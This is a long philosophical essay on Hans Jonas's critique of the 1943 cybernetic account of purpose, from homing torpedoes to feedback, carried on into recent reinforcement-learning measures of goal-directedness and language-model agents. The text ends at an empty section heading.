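# Hans Jonas's critique of cybernetic purpose, and whether it holds for modern AI agents

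## The claim of 1943 and Jonas's reply

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the United States during the 1940s. One of its founding ideas was that science could bring back purpose, a concept then out of favour, by treating it as a property of any system that uses its own errors to steer itself. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out this idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). On their account, a torpedo homing on its target and a cat chasing a mouse are both purposeful and can be analysed in the same way. The philosopher Hans Jonas replied ten years later in "A Critique of Cybernetics". He argued that such machines serve purposes but have none of their own, because only living things have needs and can lose their existence.

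Jonas was writing about machines whose designers had fixed both the goal and the rule for reaching it. Engineers now train controllers whose rules nobody wrote, and they run language models as agents that work through long tasks with tools and a memory. Jonas's reply contains several arguments, and whether it covers these systems depends on which argument is considered, since one can fail while another holds. In all of them he criticizes an idea from control engineering that a few numbers can illustrate.

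### Control by error

James Watt fitted his steam engine with a governor, which has two heavy balls hanging on rods at either side of a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise, and a linkage closes the valves that admit steam. When it slows down, the balls sink and the valves open again. This keeps the speed near one value under heavy or light loads without an operator. The governor works by negative feedback, in which the gap between a system's present state and a target state drives an action that reduces the gap. A machine that corrects its own action in this way is a servo-mechanism. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) named the new field after the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the distant root of "governor", partly in honour of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors.

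One line of algebra in the same book explains why such a system holds steady. Let a motor multiply whatever input it receives by A, and let a fraction λ of its output come back and subtract from the original input X. The output is then

X · A / (1 + λA).

With λ = 1 and A = 10, the output is 0.91 of X. If the motor loses half its strength, so that A falls to 5, the output is still 0.83 of X, a drop of about 8 percent. Without feedback, the output would fall by half. This steadiness under disturbance is a large part of why a servo-mechanism looks as if it were pursuing a goal.

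Feedback can also make an error worse. Suppose a ship is 10 degrees off its heading and the steering gear removes half of the remaining error at each step. The error runs 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and keeps shrinking towards zero. If the gear instead corrects by 2.2 times the error, it turns the ship back 22 degrees and leaves it 12 degrees off on the other side. The next error is 14.4 degrees on the original side, and the one after that is more than 17 degrees on the other. If each correction is k times the error, each error is (1 − k) times the one before it, so the errors shrink only while k is between 0 and 2. Between 1 and 2 the ship overshoots but still settles (with k = 1.5 the errors go 10, −5, 2.5). At exactly 2 it swings between 10 and −10 for ever.

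Delay causes a similar problem even when the correction is the right strength. A correction equal to the error (k = 1) should put the ship on course in one step. But if the gear works from a reading one step old, and the ship has been 10 degrees off for two readings, the errors go 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and then repeat, because the gear applies a second full correction to an error that has already gone. Wiener described steering engines that break into growing oscillation, which engineers call hunting.

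Wiener came to the subject through gunnery. Early in the Second World War, aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived, and Wiener and Bigelow set out to build a device that would predict that position. The project did not succeed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it left Wiener thinking of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and a goal. Because the system included a pilot and usually a gunner, he and Bigelow had to describe human action in the same terms as the apparatus, and they came to think that voluntary movement itself depends on feedback. Someone picking up a pencil wills the action without deciding which muscles to contract, while the nervous system receives continuous feedback on how much of the movement remains.

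If so, the human body should sometimes oscillate as a hunting ship does. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes patients overshoot the mark in a voluntary act and fall into uncontrollable oscillation. He answered at once that there was one. Physicians called it purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The patient seems well at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water from the table to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

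The tremor is good evidence that people use feedback to reach their goals, since the two men put the question before they knew the answer. But the patient still wants the water while the loop is failing. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves describe the purpose as unfulfilled, which presupposes that the patient still has one. The case therefore does not show whether feedback is enough to give a thing a goal in the first place, which is what Jonas disputed.

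### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted terms that would fit both animals and machines, so they considered only an object's input (any outside event that changes it) and its output (any change it makes in its surroundings), and left out how the object is built. They defined behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings. This definition covers nearly everything, so they narrowed it by a series of divisions.

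They first classified behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind. Active behaviour may be purposeful or random. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.

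Four machines show where they drew this line:

- A roulette wheel is a machine that somebody designed to be purposeless.
- A clock has a designer with a purpose, and it runs in an orderly way, but its movement heads for no particular final state.
- A gun may serve a definite purpose, yet a person can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is no part of the gun's own performance.
- A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is, in their phrase, intrinsically purposeful.

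"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. They correct a torpedo's course, but not a snake's strike at a frog, which is over before a signal could travel from the eye to the brain and back to the muscles. The paper reserves the word "teleological" (from "teleology", explanation by ends or purposes) for the feedback kind, so there it means only "controlled by negative feedback". But the paper also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with a class of purposeful behaviour that has none. Presumably this means that the snake must at least see the frog before it strikes, since the paper adds that signals from the goal are needed "at some time".

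The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it without anticipating where the source will move, while a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions at once, one for the target and one for the stone, and using a sling or a bow takes more. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that part of the gap between human beings and other mammals might lie in how many such predictions a nervous system can combine. The scale does not separate living things from machines, so a machine and an animal that predict equally well have the same place on it.

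The weak spot in the scheme is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called their own definition of purposeful behaviour vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because they found the concept useful. The American philosopher Richard Taylor criticised this vagueness in 1950, three years before Jonas. It is a bigger problem for machines than for human beings. The three wrote that the concept of purpose rests on our awareness of voluntary activity, and that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, however an observer interprets it. Nothing similar supports the claim that a torpedo has a purpose, which depends on the outward definition alone.

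In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set questions of causality aside and treated purposeful systems as compatible with determinism. They did not revive final causes, the old notion of an end that brings about the events leading up to it. They thought teleology had fallen into discredit because people took it to mean a cause that comes later than its effect, and when scientists rejected that idea, they rejected purpose along with it.

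Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledged "deep differences" in how organisms and machines work inside. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids (substances of very large molecules or fine particles), while machines are mostly metal. Currents in organisms are usually ionic, and those in electrical machines are mainly electronic. Machines gain their flexibility through speed, and organisms through their number of parts. A television receiver scans a picture point by point at about 20 million points a second, while the human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at the same time. Even so, the paper claimed that no *qualitatively* distinct characteristic, present in one group and absent from the other, had appeared so far. Every difference it listed concerns materials or performance. Jonas built his reply on a difference missing from the list, that an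 organism must keep working in order to go on existing at all, while a machine need not.

### Jonas's essay

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German Jewish philosopher who wrote his doctoral thesis at Marburg under Martin Heidegger, on Gnosticism, a group of religious movements of late antiquity. He left Germany in 1933. During the Second World War he served in the British Army and worked out the first version of his philosophy of biology in letters to Lore Weiner, whom he married in 1943. After the war he learned that his mother had been murdered at Auschwitz. He moved to Canada in 1950 and to New York in 1955, where he taught at the New School for Social Research for two decades. Many readers know him for a later book on ethics and technology, *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

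Jonas presented "A Critique of Cybernetics" to a seminar on 14 January 1953 and published it the same year. He reprinted it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), a collection of his essays on the philosophy of living things. The book found a second audience much later. Di Paolo, reviewing the new edition of 2001, thought it well timed because cognitive scientists were just beginning to take value and emotion seriously.

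In a footnote to the essay, Jonas directs his criticism less at working cyberneticians than at writers who drew large philosophical conclusions from their work, such as the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop and the political scientist Karl Deutsch. He did not object to the engineering itself. Northrop had been a guest at the Macy conferences, the meetings in New York from 1946 onward at which engineers, physiologists and social scientists discussed the new ideas, and Wiener recorded that he was there to assess their philosophical significance. Sachs's *Naturalized Teleology*, a 2022 draft, distinguishes scientific cybernetics, which deals with signals, noise and feedback in engineering, from philosophical cybernetics, which uses the same concepts in the same sense to explain animal behaviour and even thought.

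Jonas took the philosophical version seriously. If one mechanical model applied to both matter and mind, he wrote, it would overcome the split between them that older materialism had left open, and give science a single scheme for the whole of reality for the first time since Aristotelianism. He wanted to know whether the concept of purpose would keep its meaning under such a model. That depended on the definitions in the 1943 paper, so his reply to Northrop and Deutsch had to address its torpedo example.

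The word "intrinsic" in that paper causes trouble in nearly every later discussion. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo's purpose intrinsic because the torpedo corrects its own course, whereas a gun needs a person to bring it onto the target. They mean that goal-seeking is built into how the torpedo behaves. In the sense that matters to Jonas, a purpose is intrinsic only if it is the thing's own, so that success or failure matters to the thing itself. One can test for the 1943 sense by moving the target after launch and watching whether the torpedo turns. The test for Jonas's sense is to ask who loses anything if it misses, and the answer is the crew that fired it or the commander who gave the order.

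So the torpedo has intrinsic purpose in the first sense but not in the second. These claims are consistent, so Jonas cannot refute the 1943 paper merely by pointing out that torpedoes do not care. He has to show that when people call an animal purposeful, they mean something the 1943 definition leaves out, and that animals really have it. Nor does it help a defender of cybernetics to point to a machine that corrects itself better than a torpedo does, because better self-correction is evidence of purpose only in the first sense.

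Jonas makes four separate arguments to this end, and a claim about knowledge stands behind them:

- An outside observer can see a process arrive at a final state, but that alone does not make the state a goal.
- A machine serves the purposes of the people who build and use it, and serving a purpose is different from having one.
- Feedback connects a sensor to a motor, whereas in an animal a need or concern of its own stands behind both perceiving and moving.
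- A machine exists whether it is running or idle, but an organism exists only by keeping up its metabolism, the constant exchange of matter and energy by which it rebuilds itself, so only the organism has a stake in what it does.
- We can recognise purpose in other living things because we are living bodies ourselves, a claim that Jonas developed most fully in "Is God a Mathematician?", another essay in the 1966 book.

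## Whether a goal can be read off behaviour

Jonas's first argument is against defining a goal as a "final condition", as Rosenblueth and colleagues had done. If that is all a goal is, Jonas replied, then death is the goal of life, since every life ends in it, and maximum entropy is the goal of everything else. (Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy and matter have spread out, and an isolated system tends towards the state in which it is greatest.) This definition gives every process a purpose, so it cannot distinguish purposeful processes from the rest.

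The rest of the definition, which requires a definite correlation with some other object or event, narrows it very little. A dying animal ends up in a definite spatial relation to the ground it falls on, and its death coincides with many other events. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observes that the 1943 paper uses the word "correlation" only once and never defines it, and he takes it to mean only that two things stand in some relation.

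The machines that Rosenblueth and colleagues chose as examples also cause trouble for their definition. They offered the roulette wheel as a machine without purpose, yet the ball always comes to rest in a numbered pocket, which is a final condition with a definite relation to another object. They called the wheel purposeless because its makers designed it to be so, but that is a fact about the makers rather than about the wheel's behaviour. They could have excluded the wheel as passive, since a croupier supplies the energy, but then fitting a motor would give it a purpose.

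"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes the clock as purposeless because its movement heads toward no particular final state. Jonas adds the example of a planet, which also keeps returning to where it was. But a clock that nobody winds eventually stops, and that is a final state. Taken literally, the definition implies that the clock has no goal while it runs and reaches one when it stops working.

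A torpedo may hit the ship, or it may run out of fuel and sink. Both endings are final, so finality cannot be what makes the hit a success and the sinking a failure. Jonas concedes to the cyberneticians that the target acts on the torpedo through a "message" and does not pull it as a magnet pulls an iron filing. The noise of a ship's propellers is too weak to drag a torpedo through the water. It only affects how the steering gear sets the rudder, while the torpedo's own motor drives it forward.

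### What feedback adds

Including negative feedback in the definition limits which things count as purposeful. An engineer can check whether a device steers by its distance from a target state. Thermostats, governors and homing torpedoes do, but stones, planets and roulette wheels do not. Death does not count as an animal's goal either, because no organ measures how far the animal is from dying and works to close the gap.

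Jonas accepts that this definition picks out a real class of machines, but objects that it names only a technical pattern. Because "teleological" means nothing more than that in the 1943 paper, calling a governor teleological adds nothing to the engineer's description of it, and the word cannot be used to conclude that governors and cats both have purposes in the ordinary sense. That conclusion needs a separate argument that the ordinary word "purpose" referred to feedback all along. Such an argument is hard to give because the tremor patient of the previous section still wants the water while his feedback fails.

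The definition is also circular. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the error that controls a feedback system as the difference between its present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so an observer has to know the goal before he can identify the error. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but the heater is too weak to warm the house above 18, someone who watches only the temperature will see it settle at 18 and take that for the goal. The dial shows the correct goal, but reading it means looking at how the device works, and the 1943 method deliberately left out internal organisation. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, remarked that critics of the 1943 paper had mostly attacked its black-box behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological". He thought both sides accepted the concept of feedback itself more or less intuitively.

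### Taylor against Rosenblueth and Wiener

Taylor's paper opened an exchange that ran through a single volume of the journal *Philosophy of Science* in 1950. He went through the 1943 definitions in turn. The definition of behaviour, for instance, is so broad that a still object is "behaving" if others move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees, switches a heater on and off several times an hour, and uses up fuel. We call the temperature its goal and the rest side effects because we bought it to control the temperature.

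Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper, and complained that he had never said what he meant by purpose. They also offered a new example, a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human drives the car or sensors and mechanical controls guide it.

It may make no difference to the man on the road, since he has to jump out of the way in either case. The example is weaker as a reply to Taylor because it assumes the purpose at the outset. Without that assumption, an observer sees a car that stays behind a pedestrian and gets closer. The car would look the same for a while if its driver were lost and wanted to ask for directions.

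In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted that the complaint was fair and offered his own conception of purposeful behaviour, which requires a desire for some future state of affairs and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. Neither has to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that an agent, unlike an observer, can know his purpose without watching his own behaviour.

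This deals with both death and entropy, since hardly anyone desires death and nothing desires entropy. But it also means that an observer can no longer read purpose off behaviour, and that creatures without beliefs have no purposes. Jonas could not have accepted the second consequence, because he wanted to credit very simple organisms with purposes too.

### Persistence and plasticity

Other philosophers thought that behaviour could reveal a goal if one looked at enough of it. The biologist and philosopher Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 all looked beyond where a process ended and asked whether it would still have ended there if things had gone differently. Their work produced two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same end by different routes from different starting points, and persistent if it makes up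 for disturbances on the way. A rat that finds the food after an experimenter blocks its usual passage shows both.

Sommerhoff gave the idea a precise form, which a gun tracking an aircraft can illustrate. The aircraft's position at one moment affects both where the shell needs to arrive and where the gun points. Had the aircraft been elsewhere, both would have been different, but they would still have matched. A gun fixed in one direction could also hit an aircraft that flew into its shell, but its aim would not have matched where the shell needed to arrive if the aircraft had been elsewhere.

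A marble in a bowl is an obvious difficulty, because it returns to the bottom whichever way it is pushed and so seems both plastic and persistent. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature however hot it was to begin with, so maximum entropy would again count as a goal. Nagel's remedy was to require that the factors that compensate for each other be able to vary independently. His main example was body temperature. Sweating normally increases as the body warms, but a drug can break this link by stopping a person from sweating. A marble's displacement and the force that returns it cannot vary independently, because the position determines the force.

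The condition excludes the marble and the coffee. It also excludes death, although death is a highly plastic end that everyone reaches, by countless routes. When a doctor removes one cause of death, no other process in the patient speeds up to compensate.

It is less clear that the condition can be applied without first deciding what counts as the system. In Watt's governor, the linkage ties the valve to the balls as firmly as gravity ties the force on the marble to its position. Someone could unbolt the linkage, but they could also move the marble to a flat table. If we say that the first change damages the governor while the second removes the bowl altogether, we are relying on an idea of which parts belong to the mechanism and what they are for.

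In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised a different problem, that of the missing goal-object. A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. There is no mouse for it to reach any correlation with or receive signals from, and no route from the present situation will end in a catch. Defining the goal as whatever the cat would reach in suitable conditions does not solve the problem, because the same cat would drink a bowl of cream if someone put one down, and it was not waiting for cream. The mouse seems to be the goal because the cat expects one, and that leads back towards Taylor.

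The repair works better for a torpedo circling in an empty sea than for a cat. An engineer can say what the torpedo's steering gear would do if a ship came within range, and there is no further question about what the torpedo expects. The missing object is therefore a less serious problem for a cybernetic account of torpedoes than for one of cats, which roughly matches Jonas's view of where the trouble lay.

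### A reward for any behaviour

Jonas's objection has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program picks its actions by a rule called its policy, and training is meant to increase a number called its reward. After training, an observer may have the policy but not know what the program is aiming at, and may try to infer from its actions a reward that would explain them.

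Any policy is optimal under some reward function. The reward can be defined as 1 for each step on which the system does what the policy does, and 0 for every other step. Over 100 steps the policy collects 100, which is the maximum, and a policy that departs from it once collects 99. This holds for a chess program, for a program that moves at random according to a fixed list, and for a stone whose only "action" is to stay where it is. Jonas had called whatever state a process ended in its goal, and defining the reward this way does the same with every step of the process.

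Researchers who want to measure goal-directedness have to block this move. One option is to count a goal only if it describes the behaviour more briefly than a list of the actions would. The reward described above fails this test because it contains the whole policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in a definition of this type that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. If the system makes only one choice between two options, the list is too short for any goal to compress. The definition also depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent that minimises water flow.

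### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. To test whether the rock is an agent, they propose looking at what it would do in a wider pipe. It would behave the same way, so it is not an agent.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it sets off with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it sets off to the right, and 0.3 if it sets off to the left. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to setting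 off left. It will also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, because setting off to the left is then the best way to end up on the right.

The same kind of experiment can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse will then stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to the cheese. This bears on Taylor's doubt about picking out the goal among the many effects of a process, because such experiments let us identify the goal without consulting the purposes of whoever built or bought the system.

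Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the agents and their goals without false positives, but the proof assumes, among other things, that every agent does the best it can in every situation and that the experimenter can change each part of the setting in a way the agent can respond to. A torpedo in a test tank comes closer to meeting these conditions than a cat does, because a cat that fails to adapt may have no goal, or may be tired or slow to notice.

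The definition works well on Jonas's examples. Planets and roulette wheels do not adapt, and no animal changes its habits to make sure that it still dies. The result for the thermostat is surprising. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater rewired so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

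The homing torpedo is in the same position. It follows a ship that turns, but with its rudder connected backwards, it will steer away from every ship it hears. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy is frozen after training and will not respond to a change in what its actions do. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. They add that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, an idea Jonas would have welcomed.

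But some animals fail in the same way. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. When a fly appeared above them, the frogs struck downwards, and they did not learn to correct the mistake. A frog snapping at flies clearly has a purpose in Jonas's sense, because it must eat to live. So Kenton's test cannot be detecting what Jonas meant by purpose.

A language-model agent may well pass the test that the frog fails. Its weights are fixed, like a frozen policy's, but it can read in a tool's output that a command now has the opposite effect and choose a different command. Because it can adapt this way within a single task, without retraining, the conclusion about frozen policies does not automatically apply to it.

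### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure, whereas Kenton and colleagues gave a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues start from Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. To calculate their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, an investigator first picks the choices to explain and a goal that might explain them. The investigator then works out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from choosing at random to never making a mistake, assuming nothing beyond the goal and the level. Finally, the investigator takes the level that best fits the actual behaviour and calculates how much better it predicts the choices than random guessing does.

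In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting model also assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability this model assigns to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

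A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, finds the cheese half the time. Assuming that it is pursuing cheese predicts its choices no better than guessing, so it scores 0 for that goal, however regular its behaviour, but it scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the right. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the all-purpose reward of the earlier section by letting the investigator define goals over things other than the system's own actions, such as the states of its surroundings. If actions are included, every policy that always responds in the same way to the same situation gets the top score. They point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us very little.

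They tested the measure on a simulated four-by-ten grid. The controller has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra square towards the edge. When they made the controller act at random more often, its score fell towards zero, as it should. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to Jonas, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and let the controller behave optimally each time. Its score for reaching the goal fell because more ways of moving now succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the controller was aiming at the goal.

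The limiting case answers the claim about death. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Nearly all animals will be dead in two hundred years whatever they do, so their score for being dead by then is zero. The same holds for entropy in the very long run. Jonas was right that arriving at such an end is no evidence of purpose, and under this measure his intuition can be proved.

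The animal can, however, affect when it dies. The unsigned version of the measure gives a policy that does as badly as possible by some standard the same score as one that does as well as possible, so an animal that does everything to put off its death counts as just as goal-directed towards dying early as towards surviving. MacDermott and colleagues say that one could make the score negative for anything that does worse than chance, and that they left this out for simplicity. That correction would make the animal count as aiming at survival, but the unsigned version keeps part of the absurdity Jonas pointed out.

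The score also depends on the conditions under which it is measured. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a single difference in their first moves takes them into different parts of the environment. A controller trained on the cliff grid scores high there, but reversing its controls would probably send it over the edge, and Kenton and colleagues would deny that it is an agent once its training has stopped. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave that to later work. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, rather than only observing the system, and may be infeasible for large systems.

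Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, tested language models differently with another group in 2025. They gave each model its goal in the instructions, so nobody had to infer it, and measured how fully the model used its abilities to pursue that goal. They tested the model on the component skills of a task, used the results to estimate how well it should do on the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. These results apply to 2025 models and concern diligence more than the possession of goals, since a model could score perfectly and still have no goal beyond the one in its instructions.

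### What is left to the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It raises conceptual and technical problems for MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that researchers who look for goals in a model's internal states have trouble saying what would count as one. It suggests that researchers should instead study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

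That conclusion seems too strong. The mouse that always goes right scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for the right-hand side, so the score depends on which goal is tested, but any two investigators who test the same goal will get the same number. They cannot use the measure to decide which goals to test, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that the score may be misleadingly low if a system is strongly directed at something nobody thought to include. The choice of what to measure therefore still involves some of the interpretation that caused so much trouble in the 1943 definition, with its phrase "may be interpreted".

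Jonas's first argument works against the definition he was attacking but not against its successors. Kenton's test excludes the rock, the planet and the dying animal without requiring anyone to interpret a final state. If the argument was meant to show that no test on behaviour could separate goal-seeking from merely ending up somewhere, it was wrong. It is stronger as a claim about the word "purpose", since the torpedo already satisfied a workable definition in 1953 and that did not persuade Jonas. He accepted that the message from the target steers the torpedo but denied that the goal was the torpedo's own, and a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour doesn't show whose goal it is.

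## Serving a purpose and having one

Jonas's second argument is that a homing torpedo serves a purpose but does not have one. In his view, when the torpedo hits a ship, it achieves what somebody else wanted.

A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose but has none of its own. A wild fox has a purpose when it hunts for itself, though it serves nobody else's. A sheepdog serves the shepherd's purpose and also has its own, such as getting food. Jonas therefore cannot conclude that a torpedo has no purpose merely because it serves the crew that fired it. He needs another argument, so he asks where in the torpedo the purpose could be.

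### Looking for the owner

The argument runs in five steps:

- No part of the torpedo has the purpose of sinking the ship. The microphones turn sound into voltages, the steering gear turns voltages into rudder movements, and each part only follows its own mechanics.
- If the purpose is on board at all, then, it belongs to the torpedo as a whole.
- Now put a human pilot in place of the steering device. He sees how far off course he is and moves the rudder, so the feedback loop is still there. If such a loop were enough to give a whole a purpose, the torpedo with its pilot would have one.
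- But in that case the purpose belongs to the pilot. He had it before he climbed in, and he can walk away with it.
- Replace the pilot with a device that has no purpose. This takes away the only purpose on board, and it cannot spread a purpose over everything that remains.

Jonas concludes that the self-steering torpedo has no purpose, however well it steers.

A cybernetician would describe the pilot as one more component that receives an error signal and sends out a correction. Jonas replies that the pilot corrects his course because he wishes to stay on target, and that the message he receives counts as information only in relation to that wish. Suppose the pilot sees the target ship drift ten degrees to the left of his bow and steers left. A saboteur in the same seat, with the same view, steers right. Whether a heading is an error depends on what each man is trying to do, not on the light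 that reaches his eyes.

The cybernetician can answer that a setting does the same job as the wish. If a technician connects the rudder one way, the torpedo closes on ships, and if he connects it the other way, it avoids them. The same signal then leads to opposite corrections, as it did with the two men. It seems right that a setting, like a wish, can determine which state counts as an error. But somebody chose the torpedo's setting for a reason, and nobody set the pilot's wish the way a technician connects a rudder.

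That contrast is less clear if the pilot is acting under orders. Jonas also considers this case from the view of the commander, to whom the pilot is a means of getting explosives to a ship. The commander can treat him as a robot and replace him with a steering device once one works well enough. It then seems that the purpose was the commander's and the pilot only served it.

The pilot does serve the commander's purpose, but like the sheepdog, he may not share it. He may not care about the ship at all, and steer towards it because he wants to obey, fears a court martial, or hopes to shorten the war. The commander's order works only because it appeals to something the pilot already wants. "Robot" describes how the pilot looks to his commander, who does not think of himself that way. If everyone in the chain of command were a robot in this sense, the torpedo would serve nobody's purpose. Jonas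 similarly complains that the cybernetician exempts himself from his own account of everyone else.

### Who minds

Rosenblueth and colleagues had compared the tremor patient, who spills his water, with a machine that chases a moving light in wider and wider swings until it misses. They found the likeness so vivid that they suggested the cerebellum's main function was to control feedback in purposeful movement.

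This is a good comparison of two control loops, but Jonas asks whose goal was missed in each case, and who minds. The patient missed his own goal, and he minds because he is still thirsty. When the machine misses the light, the engineer minds. The machine is more like the patient's arm, which fails him as the machine fails the engineer.

Another passage in the 1943 paper supports Jonas. It explains that physiologists had learned so little about voluntary action because an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain sets off the output pathways but "does not trip a purpose". So Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow accepted that the machinery of purposeful movement can run in a human body without a purpose, but they treated a torpedo's purpose as nothing more than the running of its machinery.

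But "who minds" cannot be the whole test. People sometimes pursue a goal half-heartedly and don't mind failing. Jonas also wants to attribute purposes to very simple organisms, and few people think an amoeba minds when its prey escapes. He needs a weaker test, such as whether failure makes a difference to the thing itself, as it does to an amoeba that goes without food.

### No neuron wants the mouse

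An obvious objection is that if a torpedo has no purpose because its parts have none, then cats and pilots have no purposes either. No neuron in a cat wants to catch the mouse. Each one fires when its inputs are strong enough, much as each part of the torpedo follows its own mechanics.

Inferring that a whole lacks a property because its parts lack it is the fallacy of composition. Wiener's feedback circuit is a counterexample from control engineering. Its output stays nearly steady when its motor weakens, although no component has that steadiness. A defender of cybernetics can say that purpose is the same kind of property.

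Jonas does not quite commit the fallacy. He uses the claim about parts only to rule them out as owners, and he argues separately about the whole, using the pilot. But the pilot step also proves too much. If surgeons could move a cat's brain into another body, where it went on hunting mice, the purpose would go with the brain, as it goes with the pilot. By the same reasoning, the purpose had belonged to the brain all along, and the rest of the cat only served it. The argument could then be repeated for regions of the brain and for smaller groups of cells, down to single neurons, which have no purposes. So either some whole has a purpose that none of its parts has, or nothing has a purpose.

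Jonas accepts, as he must, that there are such wholes. He holds that an organism is a whole in a way that a machine is not, because an organism has needs. Sachs includes this in his reconstruction of the torpedo argument, where the device that replaces the pilot is as unable to resist growing entropy as the rest of the machine. That may be a real difference between torpedoes and cats, but it comes from Jonas's account of living things, and the story of the pilot who climbs in and out does not establish it.

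### Machines that never had a pilot

The last three steps depend on swapping a person for a device. Rosenblueth and Wiener had already made that swap with the car in their reply to Taylor, and they saw no important difference. Jonas makes the same swap and concludes that it removes the purpose. The behaviour is the same before and after, so the swap can't show which of them is right, because they disagree about whether purpose depends on anything besides behaviour.

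The piloted torpedo does refute one claim, that closing a feedback loop is enough to create a new owner of a purpose in Jonas's sense. A woman driving home forms a loop with her car, since she steers by what she sees and steering changes what she sees next. If feedback alone were enough, the woman and car together would be a second thing that wants to get home, and nobody thinks they are.

We can learn much less from the case about a torpedo designed from the start to steer itself. When one part of a system plainly has the purpose, we have no reason to attribute it to anything else. But a system may have a purpose even when none of its parts has one. A frog has no pilot, yet we do not conclude that it has no purpose in snapping at flies.

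Jonas's description of the replacement device as a part without purpose is also less decisive than it sounds, because it describes the device by itself, and a neuron by itself is a part without purpose too. He is right that taking a purpose away cannot create one. But the engineers also added a device, and his last step assumes that the torpedo has no purpose with that device installed, which is the point in dispute.

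Still, anyone who thinks the unpiloted torpedo has a purpose of its own has to explain what the steering device contributes beyond closing the loop. The pilot closed the loop too, and nothing new came to have a purpose as a result.

### Dennett's two machines

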